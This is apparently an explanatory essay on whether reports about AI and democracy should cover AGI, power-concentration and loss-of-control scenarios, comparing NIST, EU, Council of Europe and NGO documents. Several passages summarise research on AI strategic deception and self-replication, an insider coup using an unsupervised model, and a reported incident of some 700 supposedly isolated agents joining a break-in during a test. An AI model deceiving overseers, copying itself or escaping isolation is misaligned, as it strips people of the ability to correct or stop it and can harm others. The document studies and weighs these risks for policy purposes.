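# Whether speculative advanced-AI scenarios belong in assessments of democratic harm

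## What the question is and the terms it uses

A team writing a report on artificial intelligence and democracy has to decide early whether to include a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Even without that chapter, the report covers what chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning tools already do to elections and public debate, such as faked recordings of candidates or political persuasion by machine. The chapter would add futures that nobody has observed, in which a few people direct very capable AI and no longer need citizens' cooperation, or in which AI pursues its own course and people cannot correct or stop it. Since 2023, researchers and officials have disagreed about whether to include it, and much of the disagreement is about what such a report is for.

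### What an assessment is for

An assessment is a report, framework or review that identifies and ranks harms to guide policy. Governments use the ranking to allocate money, staff and legislation. One example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote after governments at the AI Safety Summit called for it. The report defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and argues that institutions should act in proportion to both. If the two are multiplied, a harm with a 1% chance and a severity of 1,000 scores 10, while a harm that is certain to happen and has a severity of 1 scores 1. This calculation needs a probability, and there is no agreed probability for harms that depend on AGI.

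The same experts describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Every assessment also has a scope rule that sets out which harms it will and will not consider. A harm outside the scope gets no rank, and a reader cannot tell whether the team thought it unlikely or never examined it. When a list of harms has legal force, its scope affects what companies must do. Under California's Senate Bill 53, developers of the most capable models have to identify, respond to and report loss of control over an AI system as a "critical safety incident". Companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI have to assess loss of control and reduce the risk of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook*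 (2025) gives both examples, but also finds that neither the AI literature nor older safety-critical industries offer a common, workable definition of loss of control.

A team can also leave out a harm because of how it categorizes risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) draws on 86 documents selected from 1,781 and sorts the large-scale risks in them into 13 categories. "Democracy" covers the erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions, "power" covers the concentration of political or military power, and "control" covers AI that acts against human interests. A team asked to study democracy could use only the first category without ever arguing that the other two don't matter, and so leave out an AI-assisted coup, even though it would end a democracy.

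The taxonomy adopts the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which is limited to effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". Much of the argument about the AGI chapter is over what counts as reasonably foreseeable.

### Democratic harm

Democratic harm is damage to citizens' ability to form judgments, damage to elections and other procedures, or damage to accountable and shared power. These three parts follow the division between epistemic, material and foundational impacts in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024). The journal version, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), uses the same division.

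Epistemic impacts affect whether citizens can make informed choices about representatives and policies. On election day in Taiwan in 2024, for example, a fake AI-generated video appeared in which a former rival seemed to endorse a candidate, and hundreds of thousands of people viewed it.

Material impacts are effects on democratic processes, especially voting. For example, before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received an automated phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting.

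Foundational impacts affect the principles underlying democracy, and they are slower and harder to see. Summerfield and colleagues worry, for instance, that AI will blur accountability because, when a policy fails, officials can leave it unclear whether a person or a machine made the decision, and voters then have nobody to vote out. An airline has already tried something similar with a customer, arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own bad advice.

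Summerfield and colleagues pair each class of threat with opportunities, such as automating fact-checking and helping citizens find common ground. An assessment of harm covers only the threats.

The "advanced AI systems" in the 2024 preprint's title are that year's generative models, which produce text, images, audio and video. Its main text doesn't discuss AGI or AI that escapes human control. It comes closest in the foundational class, where the researchers fear that AI could streamline state bureaucracies in ways that favor centralized, even authoritarian, rule, and that humans could be wholly or partly removed from government decisions. As presented, neither fear requires AGI. The three classes could still include harms from AGI, because they sort harms by the part of democracy affected, however exotic the cause. The foundational class, which includes the airline's excuse, would also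 include someone seizing a government with an army of machines.

### From documented harm to uncontrolled AI

Harms also differ in how far they are from anything already observed. A documented harm, such as the New Hampshire call, has been observed and recorded. A projected harm is one that people expect from wider use or modest improvement of existing systems. For example, Summerfield and colleagues foresaw calls that tailor the lie to the listener, such as by misinforming someone with an old felony conviction about their eligibility to vote. These calls would require no new invention.

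An advanced-AI scenario is a possible future that depends on AI well beyond today's. That threshold has risen with each generation of models since 2024, when Summerfield and colleagues reviewed the trials and judged that language models wrote political messages at roughly human level.

One kind of scenario is power concentration, in which a few people or bodies direct very capable AI and no longer need citizens' cooperation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI companies' internal use of their own systems, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted, unsupervised access to their company's next model and begin using it to gather power for themselves. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk, but one that uses highly advanced AI might need only that small group. *Preparing for the Intelligence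 Explosion* (2025) also discusses automated armies and civil services that stay loyal to whoever commands them. In the extreme case, one country, company or person holds nearly all global power.

The other kind is uncontrolled AI, or loss of control. Some definitions are stricter than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI that operates "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The EU Code's wording, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so a temporary failure could qualify. One policy practitioner, in an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), complained that the term covers "a very wide spectrum", which at its mildest includes a chatbot getting around one of its safety rules.

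The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any machine resisting them. This is hard to distinguish from an advanced stage of the blurred accountability that Summerfield and colleagues describe.

"Speculative" means resting on assumptions that nobody has observed to hold, and it is a matter of degree. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that an AI system might need in order to escape control. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether the test measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. The paper uses these ratings to grade each property from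 "speculative" through "weakly plausible" to "highly plausible", with matching grades for evidence that points the other way.

Loss of control as a whole was rated "weakly plausible", but the ratings of its parts vary. Strategic deception, where a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal, has the broadest evidence and was also rated "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication, where a system copies itself without human help, remained "speculative" because the only two studies disagree. Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, was rated "weakly implausible". A scenario that needs all three therefore depends on claims with quite different levels of support.

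These grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence and do not estimate probability. They cover systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed. The lead author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so a grade as modest as "weakly plausible" is unlikely to reflect a wish to downplay the danger. The researchers add that it may be impossible to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly, in which case the evidence would remain weak even if the danger were real.

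Claims about near-term harms can be speculative too. Summerfield and colleagues list deepfake videos from elections in seven countries but report "scant evidence" that any of them materially affected a result. It is documented that the videos circulated, but the claim that they swung an election is a guess. "Speculative" therefore fits particular claims better than whole topics, and a team that applies it to everything about AGI has ranked those harms before examining them.

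### AGI and "Super Intelligence"

AGI is the most troublesome dividing line in the debate because experts disagree about whether a given system qualifies. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of people to measure ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Google DeepMind's scheme grades performance and breadth separately and puts the leading language models of its time at a first level, "Emerging AGI". The researcher François Chollet instead judges systems by how efficiently they learn unfamiliar skills.

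Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that these approaches to defining AGI measure different quantities, so more evidence about AI will not make them converge. As an illustration, he checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks against five families of definition. One family supported the claim, three did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the count illustrates the problem but does not establish whether current systems are AGI.

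The dispute became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles close in spirit to Chollet's idea. Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, but the organizers had already warned that a full score would not prove AGI. The researchers Musser interviewed that month for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* disagreed just as much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would not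 have to take in the entire internet first.

This makes "AGI" a poor basis for a scope rule. The AGI chapter would be about the present on Agüera y Arcas's view, and about something that does not exist on Bach's. A rule based on what a harm requires, such as one person being able to replace soldiers or officials with obedient machines, works whichever definition is used.

"Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order covers websites, reports and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch, and for now gives the new term the old legal meaning. That meaning includes any machine-based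 system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so a spam filter could qualify. In those documents, the phrase therefore no longer marks a future system. Statutes still refer to artificial intelligence, California has told its own agencies to keep the older term, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in State Department and Energy Department material.

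### Why the question arose in 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people could use it to write a plausible political speech. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter warned of propaganda flooding information channels and of humanity losing control of its civilization. That May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among others, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Countries with about half the world's population were also preparing to vote in 2024, amid predictions that AI fakes would disrupt the campaigns. Anyone planning a report on AI and democracy in 2023 therefore had to deal with warnings about both the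 next year's elections and human extinction. The *Journal of Democracy* printed essays on both in a single issue.

This has led to three positions. Some hold that an assessment should cover only the harms that existing AI causes or will soon cause, because evidence about those harms can guide policy and attention to AGI would leave less for them. Others would include AGI and uncontrolled AI, because these could end self-government and a society can only prepare for them in advance. Others reject this distinction because they see current harms and speculative scenarios as earlier and later stages of one process, in which people gradually lose influence over the institutions that govern them.

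## How policy documents have treated speculative AI scenarios

Few officials or researchers argue for any of these three positions at length. Most settle the matter with a sentence about scope, the table of contents, or their choice of interviewees. Some exclude advanced-AI scenarios by a stated rule, some give them their own category, some put them next to present harms without ranking the two, and some never mention them. The most detailed American document and the most detailed European one take nearly opposite approaches.

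### NIST's evidence rule

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary technical standards, published guidance for organizations that build or use generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a "profile", a version of the agency's general risk framework adapted to one technology. It describes twelve risks, including invented facts, privacy leaks and biased output, and suggests ways to manage them.

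The profile covers only risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when NIST wrote it, which excludes, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. NIST limited the profile this way because it defines risk much as the *International AI Safety Report* does and considers the science of measuring AI too immature to estimate many risks even in existing systems.

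The rule sorts harms by the system that causes them, regardless of when the damage occurs. NIST's example of a slow harm is the long-term effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. That harm qualifies however long it takes, because existing tools can produce the disinformation. A seizure of power that required a more capable model would not qualify, even if such a model were a year away.

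Of the twelve risks, "information integrity" is the most relevant to democracy. It covers cheaply produced content that could be used in large disinformation campaigns. Elections and political power do not appear in any of the twelve headings.

The first risk on NIST's list, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, does not fit the rule well. NIST introduces it with the words "In the future", and the studies available at the time found that chatbots gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. NIST also acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes "lie beyond the reach of existing GAI [generative AI] tools", but recommends monitoring them.

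The weapons entry would fit NIST's rule if "evidence base" means only that researchers have studied a risk, whatever they found. There were experiments on weapons, even though the results were reassuring. But under this reading uncontrolled AI would now qualify too, because there have been experiments on it. The 19 studies that Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded would be enough, although many of them are weak. If NIST instead meant that the evidence must show existing systems causing harm, it should have removed the weapons entry.

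Politics probably played a part too. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which directed NIST to write the profile, defined the most capable models partly by three dangers they might pose: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The profile has entries for weapons and cyberattacks but none for evading control. In a footnote, NIST quotes the order's technical criteria, such as training on broad data and tens of billions of parameters, but leaves out the three dangers.

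Another footnote also omits loss of control. In it, NIST suggests that organizations could sort the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and societal risks, a scheme it takes partly from the interim edition of what became the *International AI Safety Report*. That edition lists loss of control as a malfunction. NIST's list of malfunctions includes invented facts, dangerous recommendations and bias, but not loss of control. The agency does not explain why it made an exception for weapons but not for loss of control. Perhaps it was because in mid-2024 there were controlled trials on weapons to cite, and very little similar research on AI that resists people.

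NIST left room to add risks in later updates, but in April 2026 its catalogue entry for the profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) still gave the July 2024 version. By then, President Trump had revoked the order behind the profile. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the parent framework. Revising the profile in the same way would weaken its closest link to democracy without adding anything about AGI. A scope rule based on evidence therefore doesn't protect documented harms from being dropped for other reasons.

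### Risks at the frontier

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. That focus goes back to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

The British government had announced five objectives for the summit. Before it began, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports democratic institutions abroad, proposed a sixth in *How AI might impact democracy*, which was to safeguard democratic systems against both current and future threats from AI. WFD reasoned that if AI erodes democracy now, people will also lose the means of controlling frontier AI later. The government did not add this objective.

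The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has no category for democracy, and the relevant material is spread over all three. Manipulation of opinion comes under malicious use, and loss of control comes under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks include the erosion of human autonomy, which covers growing dependence on AI for decisions. Power concentration has no section of its own, although the 2025 edition had one on market concentration.

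The advantage of this arrangement is that the experts can include loss of control but describe the evidence for it separately, so it gains no credibility from the better-documented harms around it. The drawback is that nobody assesses the total damage to democracy. A minister who wanted to know whether AI threatens self-government would have to assemble the answer from chapters that different specialists wrote for different purposes.

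Over six weeks, the research organization Power for Democracies merged ten frameworks into one database, according to its own account, reproduced in the Living Library's *AI and democracy*. The frameworks included the 2026 Safety Report, a survey by the Carnegie Endowment and the Brennan Center's work on US elections. The team then linked each entry to the aspects of democracy it affects, such as representative government or popular participation. The database contains 144 "documented AI threats to democracy".

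"Documented" here appears to mean listed in at least one of the ten sources. If so, an entry may be a projected harm or an advanced-AI scenario, and the count of 144 doesn't measure harm already done. A database like this brings scattered categories together, but what it covers depends on the scope rules of the sources the team chose.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and asked its 40 members to synthesize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. This mandate could support either a narrow or a wide scope, since there is published research on AGI as well as on deepfakes. But the resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, which would make it an awkward place to examine a coup by automated soldiers, one of the most direct threats to democracy that anyone has proposed.

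### The EU's Code of Practice

The recitals of the European Union's AI Act (2024), introductory passages that guide its interpretation, list present and future dangers together. Their examples of systemic risks that general-purpose models may pose include harm to democratic processes, the spread of false content, and models that copy themselves or slip out of control because their aims differ from what people intended.

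Under the Act, a systemic risk must have actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on society and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A clone of a candidate's voice doesn't obviously meet the second condition, because anyone can make one with a small, cheap tool. The Act separately requires labels on deepfakes, and it classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk.

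The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code specifying which systemic risks developers had to assess. Their first draft, in November 2024, gave loss of control and large-scale persuasion the same standing. The entry on persuasion mentioned election interference and loss of trust in the media. The draft also listed large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The experts had moved discrimination and most other risks to fundamental rights and society onto a second list, which companies could consider when deciding what else to assess.

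Civil society groups objected strongly to the second list. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process because it saw no real protection for the public's access to reliable information. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, protested that fundamental rights had become optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act told the Commission that they had not agreed to this. These critics objected that companies had to assess loss of control but could use their own judgment about discrimination, which is compatible with believing that loss of control matters.

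The experts kept the four compulsory risks in the final Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. The definition of harmful manipulation, one of the four, covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or important decision-makers, and includes damage to democratic processes as a possible result. Democratic processes and power concentration also appear in a longer list of further risks. Each company has to go through that list, but it decides for itself which of those risks its model poses on a systemic scale.

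The Code's priorities are therefore nearly the opposite of the NIST profile's. A company that follows NIST manages disinformation and leaves loss of control aside, while one that follows the Code always assesses loss of control and mass manipulation but decides for itself whether the other threats to democracy apply to its model.

NIST judged risks by the existing evidence, which is strong for deepfakes. The EU document focused on dangers specific to the most capable models, and deepfakes fit that description poorly. A harm can be widespread and well documented without being specific to advanced AI. That distinction matters little to someone writing about democracy, because voters suffer the same damage from a crude tool as from a sophisticated one, though it matters much more to a regulator deciding which developers should face requirements.

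### The Council of Europe's treaty and resolution

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, and it mentions no particular kind of AI. The definition covers image generators and would also cover AGI.

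*Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), a report to the organization's Parliamentary Assembly, quotes the central provision, Article 5. Governments that join must seek to ensure that AI is not used to undermine "the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes". Throughout the life of AI systems, they must also seek to protect their democratic processes, including people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

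This wording covers both a deepfake campaign and an AI-assisted coup. Uncontrolled AI fits less easily, because nobody is obviously "using" an AI that pursues its own course. The duty to protect democratic processes throughout a system's life suits that case better.

The convention's exemptions may matter more than its definition. It doesn't apply to national defense, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet released, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The hypothetical executive who uses an unreleased model to gain power would be working close to both exemptions, so the treaty could leave out most of this scenario even though it takes no position on speculative scenarios.

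Governments have been slow to join the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification in May 2026 and counted 21 signatories in June. The encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe member states. In June, the Assembly was still urging governments to ratify the treaty so that it could enter into force.

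The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which consists of members of national parliaments, has been much more explicit about the future. On June 24, 2026, it adopted a resolution with the same title as Bergamini's report. Most of the resolution concerns surveillance, biased data, deepfakes, bot farms and political micro-targeting. It then warns that developments could lead to a "super" AI that surpasses human abilities, might develop its own consciousness, and escapes human control "with disastrous consequences". The next paragraph warns that control of data, energy and computing could concentrate power in a few private hands.

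Bergamini, the Italian parliamentarian who drafted the text, had been more cautious in the report behind it, describing the idea of a conscious super AI replacing elected representatives as "currently just a hypothesis" and giving priority to monitoring the "very real threats" that today's AI already poses. In the report's list of threats to democracy, the entry on concentrated power is about technology companies. The possibility that super AI would be impossible to control appears two chapters later, under geopolitics, in a passage about rivalry between states and treaties modeled on nuclear arms control.

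The resolution is shorter than the report and omits the caveat, so someone who read only the resolution would not learn that its drafter thought the scenario hypothetical. The Assembly neither estimates a probability nor cites evidence in that paragraph. It also ties loss of control to machine consciousness, which makes the scenario look more speculative than necessary, since a system could resist correction without being conscious.

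Before adopting Bergamini's draft, the Assembly added three recommendations, on gaps between the rules for AI and those for online platforms, on carrying out the convention, and on Europe's technological independence. It didn't change the sentences on super AI, which include a request that governments "consider" red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on developing super AI. The convention already obliges governments to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. The resolution goes further because its moratorium would cover development itself. But "consider" is weak next to the plain call to sign and ratify the convention, and the Assembly can't bind governments in either case.

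Other parliamentarians focused more on the present. In April 2026 a committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organization of national parliaments, adopted its own motion. The IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026) opens by calling on parliaments to engage across the policy areas "in which AI is having an impact".

### One issue of a journal

*Will AI End Democracy?* introduces a symposium of six essays on AI in the October 2023 issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, a quarterly for scholars and practitioners. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes on catastrophic risk, the researcher Tom Davidson on "runaway" AI, and the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner on AI-generated misinformation. The other three essays cover authoritarian governments' data, jobs and inequality, and redesigning democratic institutions.

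Two of the six essays concern AI that people can't control, and the editors list the essay on misinformation between them. In their summaries, the editors give both subjects much the same urgency, writing that superhuman AI "could emerge within the next few years" and that generative AI "can flood" the media with misinformation. Only the difference between "could" and "can" indicates that superhuman AI doesn't exist yet.

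A journal can do this because its editors don't have to rank the arguments. Each author is responsible for one argument, readers make the comparisons, and ministries don't allocate money based on the order of the articles. The symposium is therefore a weak precedent for an assessment. An assessment team could copy its structure, with one chapter on misinformation and another on runaway AI, but it would still have to compare the two risks.

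The journal later ran "AI's Real Dangers for Democracy", an essay with a narrower focus, which appeared in Portuguese translation as *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia* (2026). It opens by listing how campaigns and their opponents used AI in 2024: chatbots that imitated politicians, cartoon avatars that softened candidates' images, and fake intimate pictures of women running for office.

### Reports for democracy organizations

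Democracy-support organizations have mostly written about current AI tools. The International Republican Institute (IRI), an American nonprofit that works with governments and civil society groups abroad, began a program on generative AI in the summer of 2023 because its partners asked for help. IRI's *Democracy in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) came out of interviews and a six-month working group of more than 20 experts. It is intended for officials and civil society groups with little technical capacity, particularly in the Global South.

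The IRI document doesn't include AGI or uncontrolled AI in its seven key risks or its closing forecasts. The risks are cheaper disinformation, harassment, falling trust, digital divides, weak accountability, loss of privacy, and too much reliance on technical fixes. The omission from the forecasts is more revealing, because IRI was willing to speculate there. The last chapter sets out eight "uncertain potential realities", including wider government surveillance, fragmented international norms, and officials who can't explain why an AI system reached a decision about public benefits.

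IRI also writes that the likelihood of these outcomes depends partly on how generative AI tools "become increasingly powerful". But it considers only a future in which more people use the same kinds of tools in more languages, and it doesn't explain why it stops there. The white paper has no explicit exclusion like NIST's. The choice is easy to defend for IRI's intended readers, because a small election-monitoring group can prepare for a government chatbot next month but can do very little about superintelligence.

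The Packard Foundation's report *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) does address speculative AI. It draws on interviews with 40 funders, researchers, advocates and policy experts, conducted in the summer and fall of 2025. Fewer than 10% of them, at most three people, said they prioritized "superintelligent" or "runaway" AI. Shevin, Born and Kirby point out that the sample leaned heavily toward people who fund work on near-term risks. The figure therefore describes the interviewees and should not be read as expert opinion about the danger.

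The minority still got a good deal of space. In a part called "Getting Ahead of the Future", one interviewee asks funders to take seriously the possibility of superhuman AI in 5, 10 or 15 years, and complains that people asked to do so "fight the hypothetical" by imagining a slightly better ChatGPT. Another wants an "empirically grounded" hierarchy of harms for AI agents that lies between fear of extinction and a focus on current harms alone. Others reject the idea that AI's advance is inevitable and ask why funders should not simply refuse it.

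A separate passage describes a "missing middle". One interviewee says that people who expect AI to be a huge deal work on existential risk, while people who work on ethics and fairness mostly think AI isn't very good. On this account, the disagreement over scope is partly about what matters and partly about how capable AI will become, so two people who value elections equally could still include different scenarios in their assessments.

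Shevin and colleagues give the advanced scenarios less attention in their recommendations. They ask funders to strengthen public institutions, build independent measurement of AI's effects, confront the market power of AI companies, prepare for faster change, and support democratic institutions beyond AI. None of the five is specific to AGI, though several would help if it came. They also sort concerns differently from NIST, without using the word "speculative". They distinguish weaknesses that AI intensifies, where enforcing existing law may be enough, from new abilities, such as autonomous agents, which may need new oversight.

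*AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), the broad Carnegie Endowment survey that Power for Democracies drew on, sets out to map where "emerging AI technologies" meet a "crisis in democracy". It treats AI as complicating a political crisis that is already under way, which leads naturally to a focus on elections and public institutions as they are now. "Emerging" could include AGI, but the framing gives readers no reason to expect it.

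A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily bring in more extreme scenarios. *Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (2026), an EU-funded project by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, has a policy roadmap that runs to 2035. It starts from a concern that is already visible, the accumulation of power in private companies. Many forecasts of AGI fall well before 2035, so the roadmap covers those years whether or not it discusses AGI.

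### Whether the author predicts the scope

The documents with the clearest treatments line up as follows.

| Document | Date | Treatment of advanced-AI scenarios | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Democracy symposium | October 2023 | Side by side with present harms, unranked | To explore the challenges AI poses to democracy |
| NIST profile | July 2024 | Excluded by rule, with an exception for weapons | No existing evidence base |
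| International Republican Institute | 2024 | Passed over | None; partners wanted help with generative AI |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Unnamed, though general duties could reach them | None; it covers AI systems of every kind |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Loss of control compulsory; power concentration left to companies' judgment | Risks must be specific to the most capable models |
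| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 | Loss of control in its own section | Covers risks at the frontier of capabilities |
| Shevin and colleagues | March 2026 | Reported as a minority concern | Follows what interviewees raised |
| Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe | June 2026 | Side by side with present harms; moratorium suggested | Governance lags behind innovation |

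The table gives some support to the idea that a document's author and purpose predict its scope. IRI wrote about chatbots for small organizations that were encountering them for the first time. The Safety Report's experts covered frontier AI for governments that had met to discuss it. Shevin and colleagues mostly interviewed people concerned with near-term risks, and their report is mostly about those risks.

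Other rows fit less well. NIST and the EU's drafters both told organizations how to manage the risks of general-purpose models, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether to include loss of control. Who gave them their instructions partly explains the difference, since the AI Act asks specifically about the most capable models. But Biden's order also mentioned AI that evades human control, and NIST left it out.

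The Parliamentary Assembly's resolution suggests a moratorium on super AI, although Bergamini's report leans toward IRI's approach, as might be expected from an organization devoted to human rights and democracy. The resolution's date partly explains this. Bergamini cites two public appeals from the fall of 2025, one for international red lines on AI and the other for a ban on superintelligence, and both came too late to influence IRI or NIST. But dates don't explain the whole table, because the *Journal of Democracy* gave runaway AI a prominent place in 2023, before any of the other documents appeared.

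Eight documents are too few to show whether author and purpose explain a report's scope, especially when they were chosen because their positions are easy to describe. "Author and purpose" is also vague enough to fit almost any result after the fact. A fair test would take a new set of reports and predict each one's scope from its author and intended readers alone, before looking at the contents.

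There is stronger evidence that the documents share no standard. NIST covers risks with an existing evidence base, the EU covers foreseeable effects specific to advanced models, and the Safety Report covers risks that arise at the frontier. Deepfakes of candidates easily pass NIST's test and mostly fail the EU's, while loss of control does the reverse. Power concentration doesn't clearly qualify under any of the three. It lacks the record that NIST wanted, and the EU's drafters left it to companies, some of which might be concentrating power themselves.

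## The case for leaving speculative scenarios out

NIST excluded speculative risks in a single sentence, but advocates and scholars outside government have defended that choice at length. Their reasons differ, and the reason affects whether a scenario could be included later. Someone who objects to the lack of evidence would include a scenario once researchers had observed enough of it, but someone who thinks "AGI" is meaningless would exclude it regardless of what they observed.

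### Harms that can be shown

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, wants law and enforcement to be based on harms already observed. In a press release for its second report on generative AI, *Generative AI Potential Benefits are Overshadowed by Actual Harms* (2024), it complained that discussions of harm often turn to "hypothetical future harms that evoke science fiction".

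In their report *Generating Harms*, Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues (2024) explain that concentrating on real cases makes people ask whether the technology is fit for sensitive uses, makes companies answer for its effects, and pushes authorities to protect the people they serve. A speculative scenario can do little of this, because it has no victim who could sue and no company that a regulator could fine.

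In their chapter on elections, Fergusson and colleagues propose remedies for tricks that people have already tried. After describing the New Hampshire robocall in Biden's voice, they suggest building on the Federal Communications Commission's decision to outlaw robocalls with AI-generated voices. They also want companies to block impersonations of known political figures and filter out known election falsehoods, and a regulator could check whether a company had done either.

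Many people on this side add that attention to future AI takes money, staff and legislative time away from current harms. Fergusson and colleagues go further and describe talk of a dystopian future as an industry effort to distract people from a "dystopian present".

But EPIC doesn't keep to its own standard. In the same chapter, it predicts a "massive erosion of trust" in elections, with potentially catastrophic consequences, unless governments act swiftly. It also mentions that a Slovak party lost an election days after a fake recording of its leader appeared, which invites readers to assume a connection that nobody has established. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, also argues that fears about generative AI in elections go beyond the evidence.

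EPIC's forecasts may still be sensible. An assessment confined to past harms would be useless for planning, and a forecast of lost trust is based on things that have already happened. But once EPIC allows forecasts, it needs a rule for how far ahead evidence can support them, and "not science fiction" doesn't provide one.

The evidence about control has also changed since 2024. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and after a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents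 had joined a break-in there during a cybersecurity test.

Sinha thinks words such as "superintelligence" misdirect public concern and derail policy, and Coxon's warning is a prediction that nobody can yet check. But the break-in happened, and an outside body investigated it. A team that applied EPIC's standard evenly would have to record it as a documented failure of control, without having to accept that AI will one day escape for good.

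### Whether AGI is definite enough to assess

The objection from vagueness applies no matter how much evidence there is. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word without noticing that they want different things. Another is bad science, because no experiment can refute a claim about AGI if researchers don't specify what would count as AGI.

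They cite OpenAI as an example of shifting definitions. Its charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports from late 2024, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system might meet one definition but not the other.

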